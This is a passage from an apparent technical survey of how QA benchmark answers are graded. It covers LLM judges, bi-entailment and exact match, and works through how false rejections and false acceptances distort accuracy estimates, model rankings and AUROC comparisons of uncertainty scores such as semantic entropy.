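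Small changes to a judge's prompt can have large effects on its grades. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that its judge too often graded wrong answers as not attempted. Adding three counterexamples to the prompt raised agreement with experts on this distinction from 75.27% to 97.58% on one model's answers. If the change only moves answers between these two grades, the share of correct answers stays the same, but any score that penalizes errors more than abstentions is affected.

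### How well LLM judges agree with people

Recent judges usually agree with people on about nine answers in ten. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the long-term memory of AI agents, Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), a judge matched individual human verdicts 95.8% of the time, slightly more often than the two people matched each other (93.7%). But those people saw the judge's decision before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The labels in *AMA-Bench* came from people who worked independently.

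An overall percentage can hide a lopsided pattern of errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes:

| Judge's label | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were consistent with the reference but less specific, and bi-entailment also rejects such answers.

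Judges also reject some correct answers that differ completely from the reference. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) grades solutions to riddles, which can have more than one good answer. Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct. Their overall agreement with people was still high (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.81), close to the agreement between two people. Unlike bi-entailment, a language model can in principle use its own knowledge to recognise a valid alternative, but these judges often failed to do so.

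Using several judges has limited benefit, because the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *AMA-Bench* reports that Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers, but both could have made the same mistakes on some of them. Disagreement is more informative. When two judges in *CulturalRiddles* disagreed about whether an answer was correct, people disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed. An evaluator who can have people review only some answers could choose those on which the judges disagree.

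A judge's reliability can also depend on which system's answers it grades. In the results that Yao and Barbosa compare with their own, GPT-3.5, used as a direct judge, correctly graded 93.6% of the answers from a system that copies short phrases from documents, but only 69.5% of the answers from BingChat. The best of several alternative prompts raised the BingChat figure to 80.4%. Current judges are better, but an average over many systems could still hide such a gap. Yotkova and colleagues add that judges are expensive at scale, harder to reproduce than a fixed classifier, and prone to bias from the order and length of the texts.

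Using a language model to judge answers has become cheaper. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that only closed models such as GPT-4 judged short answers well, while open ones accepted too many wrong answers. By 2026, the open model Gemma-3 12B correctly labeled 90.0% of CoQA answers in tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. They found little benefit from using models much larger than 10 billion parameters, and none from having the judge reason before giving its verdict.

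These agreement figures can't be used to rank judges directly against bi-entailment, because they come from different questions, answers and labelling instructions. It is easier to compare which answers each rule accepts. The table applies the rules to five answers to "When did people first land on the Moon?", with the reference "1969", and assumes that the grader follows each rule perfectly. It leaves out the small trained graders because their labels depend on what they learned.

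| Rule | It was in 1969 | in the 1960s | 1969, on Apollo 11 | 1969, on Apollo 12 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Strict rule | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Relaxed rule, or entailment in either direction | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Answer entails reference | accept | reject | accept | accept | reject |
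| Reference entails answer | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Answer equivalence (Bulian and colleagues) | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Trivia rules (Li and colleagues) | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| BERTScore with a cutoff | depends on cutoff | depends on cutoff | depends on cutoff | depends on cutoff | depends on cutoff |
| *SimpleQA Verified* prompt | accept | not attempted | accept | accept | reject |
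| *Cortex* prompt | accept | reject or not attempted | accept | reject | reject |
| *Return or Revise?* prompt | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |

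## Effect on measured accuracy and on model rankings

Measured accuracy is the share of answers that a grading rule accepts. It equals true accuracy only if the rule makes no errors or makes equal numbers of false rejections and false acceptances.

### From measured to true accuracy

Let a be a model's true accuracy, f the share of its correct answers that the rule rejects, and g the share of its wrong answers that the rule accepts. Correct answers make up a share a of the total, and the rule accepts 1 − f of them. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − a, and the rule accepts g of them. The measured accuracy m is therefore

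m = (1 − f)a + g(1 − a).

Solving for a gives a correction:

a = (m − g) / (1 − f − g).

Suppose a rule accepts 60% of a model's answers, with f = 0.20 and g = 0.05. Then a = 0.55 / 0.75, or 73.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 733 would be correct and 267 wrong. The rule would accept about 587 of the correct answers and 13 of the wrong ones, for a total of 600.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction is the same formula Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

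Whether a rule understates or overstates a model's accuracy depends on the model's true accuracy, a. The two errors cancel when a = g / (f + g), which is 20% in the example, so the rule understates accuracy for any model above 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a more lenient grader, with f = 0.1 and g = 0.3, which overstates accuracy for models below 75% and understates it for those above. With a perfect entailment judge and true, complete references, bi-entailment has g = 0, so it can only understate accuracy.

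If two models share the same f and g, the measured difference in their accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − g, known as Youden's J. In the example, a true gap of 10 points becomes 7.5 points. The order of the models stays the same as long as J is positive, but a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance.

An evaluator needs people to label some of the answers to estimate f and g, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. The variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either side of 73.3% if f and g come from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, however many answers the evaluator then grades with the rule.

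### Why one correction does not fit every model

The correction assumes that f and g describe the model being graded. But bi-entailment rejects correct answers with extra detail, so a model that writes longer answers has a higher f. Suppose model A answers briefly and model B tends to add true details, with g = 0.05 for both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 80.0% |
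| False-rejection rate f | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Measured accuracy | 64.5% | 49.0% |
| Corrected with f = 0.25 for both | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Corrected with each model's own f | 70.0% | 80.0% |

The rule ranks the models in the wrong order. Correcting both models' scores with the average f widens the false gap from 15.5 points to 22.1, because the correction divides by J.

Exact match produced this kind of distortion when chatbots first took question-answering tests. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected the answers of twelve models to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settled disagreements. On average, accuracy was 24 percentage points higher by human judgment than by exact match, but the difference varied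 greatly:

| Model | Exact match | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI chat-style model. DPR and EMDR² were systems built to find short answers in Wikipedia. Exact match accepted no wrong answers, because any answer that matched a reference counted as correct. The share of correct answers it rejected is therefore f = 1 − m/a, where m is the exact-match score and a is the human-judged accuracy. It rejected 82% of InstructGPT's correct answers when the prompt had no examples, and 22% of DPR's. Adding examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent gain probably came from imitating the dataset's style.

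EMDR² had the highest exact-match score, but people ranked InstructGPT with examples first. Across all twelve models, the exact-match and human rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kamalloo and colleagues classified more than half of the 493 correct answers that exact match missed as having the same meaning as the reference. An equivalence test is designed to accept such answers.

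False-acceptance rates can differ between models too. InstructGPT prompted without examples wrote long answers that sometimes included invented details. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the judge, it accepted at least 30 of the 86 answers that people had rejected. It scored the version without examples at 77.1% accuracy, above the figure from human judgments, and ranked it ahead of the version with examples.

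In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the effect of applying one correction to two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels of two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

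Correcting each model separately did not solve the problem, because J was so low for Gemma. With one of the judges, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method starts from a model's accuracy on hand-labelled answers and uses the judge's labels only to refine that estimate. It ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points. The same arithmetic applies to an entailment model, so before correcting a comparison, an evaluator should label answers from each model being compared and check whether f and g are similar across them.

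### Three models under six rules

The human labels from Yotkova and colleagues make it possible to work out how much the choice of rule matters even if the entailment judge never errs. People sorted 999 answers from each of three models into the eight classes:

| Class | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | 235 | 102 | 242 |
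| True addition | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | 37 | 251 | 73 |
| False addition | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Adding up the counts for the classes that each rule accepts gives the accuracies below, which Yotkova and colleagues do not report. The calculation assumes that every answer has the entailment relation its class suggests.

| Rule | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
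|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers only | 11.1% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Strict rule (bi-entailment) | 37.9% | 31.6% | 34.4% |
| Answer entails reference | 59.9% | 43.7% | 58.6% |
| Reference entails answer | 41.6% | 56.8% | 41.7% |
| Relaxed rule | 63.6% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| All four correct classes | 82.8% | 53.3% | 81.2% |

Gemini's rank changes most. It comes last if every correct answer counts, but first if the reference only has to entail the answer, because a quarter of its answers were partial. Qwen comes last if only exact answers count, since it repeated the reference less often than the others. It moves ahead of Gemini under bi-entailment because it gave more correct paraphrases.

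Bi-entailment ranks the models in the same order as the count of all correct answers, but it reduces the differences between them. Qwen's lead over Gemini falls from 27.9 points to 2.8. With 999 answers per model, chance could produce a difference of up to about 4 points at this level of accuracy, so an evaluator who saw only the bi-entailment scores could not be confident that Qwen was better. The evaluator would need about 2,200 questions to establish a gap of 2.8 points.

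The gap shrinks so much partly because the false-rejection rates differ. Bi-entailment rejects 54% of GPT-4o's correct answers, 41% of Gemini's and 58% of Qwen's. If an evaluator corrected Gemini's score using the false-rejection rate measured on GPT-4o, Gemini's estimated accuracy would be 69.0% instead of 53.3%.

Gemini's first places are less certain, because the reference may not entail all of the partial answers. If the reference entails the same share of each model's partial answers, Gemini leads when that share is above about 30% under the rule that the reference must entail the answer. Under the relaxed rule, it leads only when the share is above about 83%.

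Li and colleagues measure ranking errors by the share of model pairs that a rule puts in the same order as people. If we take the count of all correct answers as the human verdict, bi-entailment orders all three pairs correctly, counting only exact answers orders two correctly, and the relaxed rule orders none correctly. However, GPT-4o's lead over Qwen is too small to be sure of, so one of the three pairs is close to a tie. In their own tests, Li and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with people on more answers than exact match did but still ranked models inconsistently on harder datasets. High agreement on individual answers therefore does not guarantee a correct ranking.

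The questions came from multiple-choice tests, which inflates the number of answers that are correct but different from the reference. For example, "sunlight" may be the only correct option for what a plant needs to grow, but without the options, "water" is just as good. Such answers make up 28% of GPT-4o's correct answers, 19% of Gemini's and 30% of Qwen's, and the shares would probably be much lower for trivia questions with a single answer. Even without them, bi-entailment would reject 36% of GPT-4o's correct answers, 27% of Gemini's and 40% of Qwen's, because they add true information that isn't in the reference. All these percentages are less certain than they look, since only one person labelled each answer.

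Removing the options from multiple-choice questions can also change model rankings. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that several models changed rank significantly when they answered benchmark questions in their own words and a language model checked their answers against reference answers.

### The same answers under several rules

The calculation above assumes a perfect judge, but real graders make mistakes. *Revisiting NLI* applied several graders to its 3,000 answers, and its agreement statistics are enough to estimate the accuracy each grader would have reported. People accepted about 73% of the answers.

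| Grader | Answers accepted | Correct answers rejected (f) | Wrong answers accepted (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with a cutoff | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| One-way entailment | 62% | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 63% | 18% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| BEM | 72% | 13% | 32% |

BEM, the trained grader from Bulian and colleagues, comes closest to the human figure, but only because it wrongly accepts almost as many answers as it wrongly rejects. If people had accepted 40% of the answers, the same error rates would give a measured accuracy of about 54%. One-way entailment understates accuracy by 11 points but separates correct from wrong answers better, with a J of about 0.71 compared with 0.56 for BEM.

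The Llama judge is a more extreme case. It accepted about as many answers as GPT-4o did, but it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its labels contained almost no information about correctness. An evaluator who compared only the two overall accuracies would not have noticed this problem.

The best evidence on bi-entailment comes from *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025), a study of systems that answer questions about documents with many versions. The study graded 17,377 answers about software twice, once with GPT-5.4 as the judge and once with a small entailment model. GPT-5.4 accepted 56.4% of the answers, and bi-entailment accepted 32.7%.

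To find out which was closer to the truth, Stuhlmann and colleagues checked 306 answers by hand, drawing more from the groups where they expected errors. Weighting those checks by the size of each group gives an estimated true accuracy of about 57.4%. By this estimate, mutual entailment rejected about 45% of the correct answers and accepted about 2% of the wrong ones, while the judge rejected 4% and accepted 3%. The estimate is rough because the checks covered only 39 of the 7,168 answers that both graders rejected. The checks also do not show how many of the false rejections a perfect entailment judge would have avoided.

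Mutual entailment understated accuracy by about 25 points but preserved the ranking of the systems. Most of the differences between systems were large. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, accuracy according to the judge ranged from 24.1% to 94.4%. The two best systems were only 5 to 8 points apart, and mutual entailment would reduce that gap to about 3 or 4 points if f and g were the same for both. Stuhlmann and colleagues suggest that the better systems rephrased their answers more, which would raise f for the most accurate systems and narrow their lead over the others.

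*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) used fixed outputs from models that process images and text and changed only how the scoring program handled replies it could not parse. On one benchmark, accuracy moved by up to 22 percentage points for some models but did not change for three models that always replied with a clear letter. On a competitive benchmark, a change of 3 points is often as large as the gap between the first and fifth models.

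All these error rates also depend on what people count as correct. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) published answers from five systems with labels based on agreement with the references. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) took a new sample of these answers and had people look up the facts without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled "incorrect" were factually correct.

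Exact match rejected 82% of the factually correct answers in the sample, and an LLM judge that saw only the references rejected 20%. Where references are outdated, a model whose knowledge is more recent than the dataset could lose points for correct answers.

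## Effect on the comparison of uncertainty scores

Researchers usually compare uncertainty scores by AUROC, which depends on the correctness labels as much as on the scores. Random mistakes in the labels make every useful score look worse than it is. Mistakes that follow a pattern can also change which score ranks highest.

### How wrong labels lower AUROC

Let A be a score's true AUROC. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong, and v the share of rejected answers that are actually right. Measuring AUROC amounts to drawing one rejected and one accepted answer many times and counting how often the rejected one has the higher uncertainty. Each draw falls into one of four cases:

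| Rejected answer is really | Accepted answer is really | How often | Chance that the rejected answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | (1 − v)(1 − u) | A |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − v)u | 1/2 |
| right | right | v(1 − u) | 1/2 |
| right | wrong | uv | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the score within each true class. The right answers that the grader falsely rejects are then no more uncertain, on average, than other right answers, and the same goes for the wrong answers that it falsely accepts. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

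observed AUROC = (1 − u − v)A + (u + v)/2.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader rejects a quarter of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one. The grader accepts 600 answers, all of them right, so u = 0. It rejects 400 answers, 200 of them right, so v = 0.5. A score with a true AUROC of 0.85 has an observed AUROC of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.25 = 0.675.

The formula multiplies the distance between the AUROC and 0.5 by 1 − u − v. A useless score stays at 0.5, and the further a score's true AUROC is above 0.5, the more it falls. When the multiplier is 0.5, a second score with a true AUROC of 0.80 has an observed AUROC of 0.65. The two scores keep their order, but the gap between them falls from 5 points to 2.5, and an evaluator needs roughly four times as many questions to distinguish that gap from chance. The order reverses only if u + v is above 1, which means that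 the grader's labels are worse than random.

The damage also depends on the model's accuracy. The next table varies only that accuracy, with the same grader and the same true AUROC of 0.85.

| True accuracy | Rejected answers that are right (v) | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 95% | 83% | 0.56 |

A very accurate model gives few wrong answers, so most of the grader's rejections are false. An evaluator who tried one uncertainty score on several models could conclude that it works best on weak models, when only the accuracy of the labels differs. False acceptances, by contrast, do the most harm when the model is usually wrong.

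This matters more for bi-entailment than for a balanced grader, because bi-entailment's errors are mainly false rejections. For the answers about software that Stuhlmann and colleagues graded, their hand checks imply u = 0.03 and v = 0.38 under bi-entailment. If the errors were independent of the uncertainty score, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as about 0.71 with bi-entailment and about 0.82 with the study's LLM judge.

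Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive a special case of the formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. If each label flips with the same probability p and the two classes are equally common, u and v both equal p, and the observed AUROC is (1 − 2p)A + p. With unequal classes, this special case can overestimate the observed AUROC. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85, 80% of answers are right and one label in ten flips at random. The special case gives an observed AUROC of 0.78, but the general formula gives 0.73, because about 31% of the rejected answers are right.

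### Errors tied to the length of the answer

A grader's errors are often related to the uncertainty score, most obviously through answer length. One common score, the negative log-probability of the answer, adds up a term for every token, so it tends to be higher for longer answers. Bi-entailment marks right answers as incorrect when they contain extra detail, and those answers also tend to be long. A score that rises with length therefore appears better at detecting errors than it is, because it gives high uncertainty to right answers that were marked incorrect.

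The effect can be large enough to put the worse score first. Take the same 1,000 answers as before, with 200 false rejections and no false acceptances, and suppose that the false rejections are the long answers. Score X ignores length and score Y rises with it:

| | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a wrong answer scores above an accepted right answer | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Chance that a wrong answer scores above a falsely rejected right answer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
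| Chance that a falsely rejected right answer scores above an accepted right answer | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| True AUROC | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| Observed AUROC | 0.675 | 0.85 |

The true AUROC compares wrong answers with all right answers. The grader rejects a quarter of the right answers, so the true AUROC is 0.75 times the first row plus 0.25 times the second. The observed AUROC compares the answers the grader rejected with those it accepted. Half of the rejected answers are right, so the observed AUROC is the average of the first and third rows. Score Y is 17.5 points better than score X on the observed AUROC but 2.5 points worse on the true AUROC.

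According to *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), Santilli and colleagues (2025) found that answer length biases both uncertainty scores and automatic graders, and that there was less distortion with graders that agreed well with people. Ielanskyi and colleagues report that Santilli's group recommended LLM judges for this reason.

Length can also be a real sign of uncertainty, since a model that does not know an answer may ramble. An evaluator can gauge how much of a score's success comes from length by testing the number of tokens as an uncertainty score of its own. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. Function calls are the structured commands that a model writes to make other software do something, such as transfer money. They graded each call by comparing its structure with that of a reference call.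 On their ten sets of tasks, length had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.64, while the best score had one between 0.71 and 0.81, so length cannot account for most of the best score's success in that study. If length did almost as well as the leading scores under a bi-entailment grader, an evaluator should suspect the labels.

### Choosing the grader to suit the score

If each grader favours certain uncertainty scores, a researcher can make a new score look good by choosing a grader that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this choice can improve a score's ranking. They counted how often each of fourteen scores ranked among the top three on question-answering tests. As a reference, they averaged the results over several LLM judges. Then, for each score, they picked the grader and settings that ranked it highest.

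| Uncertainty score | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Negative log-probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity (log-probability averaged per token) | 13% | 44% |
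| TokenSAR (weights tokens by relevance) | 6% | 6% |

Of the fourteen scores, all but TokenSAR improved. Answer length ranked in the top three as often with a favourable grader as length-adjusted semantic entropy did with the averaged judges. A single set of labels is therefore weak evidence that a new score beats the old ones, especially if the researchers who propose the score also chose the grader.

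Some of the disagreement between graders came from how the metrics were implemented. BLEU and ROUGE-2 count matching runs of words, and their standard implementations return zero if either text has fewer than four words for BLEU or fewer than two for ROUGE-2. Most of the reference answers had only one or two words, so a model could give exactly the right name and still be labeled "incorrect" under BLEU.

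LLM judges add random variation. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a score's measured AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.08 either side. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest computing the AUROC separately under each of several judges and averaging. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging in their study cost about $40. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct errors that all the judges share, such as rejecting the same right answers.

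Disagreement between the judges also helped to find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the fifteen TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious dataset faults in the majority of them. One question was what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are all types of, and its stored answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat". Bi-entailment would presumably reject every correct answer to this question.

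Tasks that a program can check avoid most of these problems. Unit tests show whether code works, so the evaluator needs no reference text. Ielanskyi and colleagues also used COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can verify, to test the graders. An answer to a COLLIE task can follow all the rules and still mean something entirely different from the stored example. Among the automatic graders, only the largest judges came close to reproducing the true ranking of uncertainty scores on these tasks, and only with a changed prompt.

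The original prompt had the judge decide whether the proposed answer meant the same as the reference answer. This is much the same standard as bi-entailment, though applied in one call instead of two. The new prompt presented the reference answer as an example and had the judge decide whether the proposed answer was correct. The result suggests that testing for equivalence can misrank uncertainty scores when a question has many good answers. It provides little evidence about trivia questions, where a correct answer usually means the same as the reference answer.

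### Comparison with human labels

Ilia and Aziz checked how often researchers validate their graders. They surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Forty of these papers used AUROC. Sixty-one used an automatic grader, and only fourteen of those compared it with human judgments. LLM judges were the most common (26 papers), followed by word overlap (19), exact or approximate string matching (14) and similarity of meaning (11).

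In the next experiment, four small models from the Llama and Qwen families answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. One person labelled every answer, and a second relabelled two of the twelve sets, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 and 0.75). The experiment compared seven uncertainty scores under the human labels and under a range of automatic graders. The scores included log-probabilities, two kinds of entropy, the confidence a model states when asked for a number, and the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the one being scored.

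Ilia and Aziz sorted the graders by F1, which here measures how well a grader's "correct" labels match the human ones. For each model and set of questions, they identified the best, middle and worst uncertainty score by human labels, and recorded how each one's AUROC changed under automatic grading. Averaging their results over the twelve combinations of model and question set gives the following changes:

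| Graders | Best score | Middle score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Medium (F1 from 0.3 to 0.7; eleven combinations) | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Bad (F1 below 0.3) | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

The best uncertainty score loses the most AUROC, as the formula for independent errors predicts, and the loss is sometimes severe. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the best score was the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 measured against human labels. Good graders lowered this AUROC by 0.11 on average, and medium graders lowered it by 0.22. But for two of the smaller models on unambiguous AmbigQA questions, medium and bad graders raised the best score's AUROC.

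Independent errors cannot fully explain these results, because they would never raise a bad score further above 0.5 and would shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the best score kept 74% of that distance under good graders, the middle one 88% and the worst 63%. With only 100 questions, chance could account for some of the difference between these figures. Chance may also exaggerate the overall pattern, because a score that ranks first on 100 answers was probably somewhat lucky, and it loses some of that luck when the labels change.

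A grader's F1 did not reliably predict how well it ranked uncertainty scores. Among graders with an F1 of about 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking closely and others did not, depending on which answers they got wrong. If a grader wrongly rejects answers to which a score gave high confidence, that score's AUROC falls, while a grader with just as many errors on other answers may not change it. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing a grader on the task it will be used for by labelling some answers by hand, computing every score's AUROC with the human labels and again with the grader's, and comparing the two rankings.

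Neither this study nor the one by Ielanskyi and colleagues tests bi-entailment as a grader. The survey does not list it either, although Ilia and Aziz could not identify the grader in seven of the papers. The two studies show that label errors can reorder uncertainty scores, but not how often errors from bi-entailment do so.

The human annotators in this experiment accepted an answer if it contained one of the references. They did not have to check its other claims unless those were nonsensical, so "1969, on Apollo 12" would pass. Even a perfect entailment judge applying the strict rule would often disagree with these labels, so a bi-entailment grader might get a low F1 here partly because it is stricter about false additions.

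### How semantic entropy groups answers

Semantic entropy uses bi-entailment too, but to compare a model's sampled answers with each other instead of with a reference. The idea is that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it in different words, while a model that is guessing will give answers with different meanings. In the version by Kuhn and colleagues, the calculation works as follows:

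1. Sample several answers to the question, usually about ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions.
4. Add it to the first group where each answer entails the other. If there is no such group, start a new one.
5. Repeat until every answer is in a group, then give each group c a probability p(c).
6. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where the sum runs over the groups.

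The probability of a group can be either the total probability that the model assigned to its members or the group's share of the samples. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The groups' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.90 with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant Canberra, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

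Grouping mistakes change the score. If the entailment model wrongly separates two of the six Canberra answers from the other four, the groups have sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the entropy rises to 1.28. The answering model then appears less certain, although its answers are the same. If the entailment model instead merges the Sydney answers with the Canberra answers, the entropy falls to 0.33.

The result can also depend on the order of the samples. *Anchor and Check* notes that this happens whenever the matching relation is not transitive. Under the relaxed rule, for example, "in the 1960s" matches both "1968" and "1969", which do not match each other. If "in the 1960s" comes first, the other two join its group and the entropy is 0. If "1968" comes first and represents its group, "1969" starts a new group and the entropy is 0.64.

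Semantic entropy does not need a reference answer, so an application can use it on questions that nobody has answered. Researchers need a reference only to evaluate the score. They grade one answer per question, often a separate one generated with little or no randomness, and check whether the wrong answers have higher entropy.

### When one entailment model both groups and grades

A researcher who already has an entailment model for semantic entropy may also use it to grade answers. The same mistake by the model can then affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness label. None of the studies above measures the size of this effect, so the following analysis is an inference from how the two procedures work.

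Three kinds of mistake are worth separating. "Measured AUROC" in the table means semantic entropy's AUROC compared with what correct labels would give.

| Mistake by the entailment model | Effect on the entropy | Effect on the label | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not see that "20" and "twenty" are the same, and both the samples and the reference vary in this way | too high | a right answer becomes "incorrect" | too high |
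| It treats "kiwi" and "kiwano" as the same fruit, when the model wavers between them and the reference is "kiwano" | too low | the wrong answer "kiwi" becomes "correct" | too high |
| It matches ten full sentences with each other, but not with a one-word reference | none | a right answer becomes "incorrect" | too low |

In the first case, the score is flawed because it marks a model as uncertain when the model is only varying its wording. Correct labels would expose the flaw by showing that a right answer had high uncertainty. But the grader makes the same mistake and labels the answer incorrect, so the high uncertainty looks justified. In the second case, the score misses the model's uncertainty, so it gives no warning of the error, and the grader labels the wrong answer correct.

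The example of 1,000 answers with 200 false rejections also shows how much this could matter when semantic entropy is compared with a score that uses no entailment model, such as the log-probability. Suppose that each score ranks a wrong answer above an accepted right answer 85% of the time. For the log-probability, the falsely rejected answers are no different from other right answers, so its true AUROC is 0.85 and its observed AUROC is 0.675. For semantic entropy, the falsely rejected answers also have scattered groups, so suppose that they score above accepted right answers 70% of the time and below wrong answers 70% of the time. Its true AUROC is then 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.81, but its observed AUROC is the average of 0.85 and 0.70, or 0.775. Semantic entropy therefore appears 10 points better than the log-probability, although its true AUROC is about 4 points lower.

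The third kind of mistake may be common, because samples from one model tend to resemble each other in style, while references are often bare names. The falsely rejected answers would then have low entropy, which would make the observed AUROC of semantic entropy lower than if the errors were independent. The net effect of the mistakes probably depends on how much the samples vary in form. They should favour semantic entropy when answers are short and have many spellings, and disadvantage it when answers are long and uniform.

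Using a different entailment model for grading only partly helps. Suppose a model always names Canberra but adds a different detail each time. Even a perfect entailment judge would put these answers in separate groups and reject each one against the reference "Canberra". Both results follow from the definition of bi-entailment, so two unrelated classifiers would agree on them. If the added details are true, correct answers are labelled incorrect, which favors semantic entropy. A grader that uses a different rule, such as a person or an LLM judge that ignores harmless additions, avoids this bias.

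Something similar may have happened with string matching in the experiment by Ilia and Aziz. One of their scores was plain entropy, which counts two samples as the same only if their text is identical. By human labels, it was the worst of the seven scores in nine of the twelve combinations. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.67. When graders with an F1 below 0.3 replaced the human labels, its AUROC rose by 0.29 on average, and its rank went from last to an average of 1.3. For Llama 8B, the graders they list as bad include exact match and BLEU with a high cutoff, which also depend on wording. A model that gives the same short, standard phrase every time has low entropy and a good chance of matching the reference word for word. This shared dependence on wording is a likely reason for the rise, though graders this strict accept so few answers that chance could have contributed.

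An evaluator can test for shared errors with a few hundred hand-labelled answers. If the entailment model's labelling errors are independent of the scores, switching to human labels should increase the distance of every score's AUROC from 0.5 by the same factor. If the AUROC of semantic entropy rises much less than that of the log-probability, or falls, the entailment labels probably inflated it.

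### Does entailment group answers better than simpler rules?

Kuhn and colleagues found that entailment models mostly agree with people about which answers mean the same thing. Grouping answers more accurately should improve the uncertainty score, but experiments that measured AUROC directly have had mixed results.

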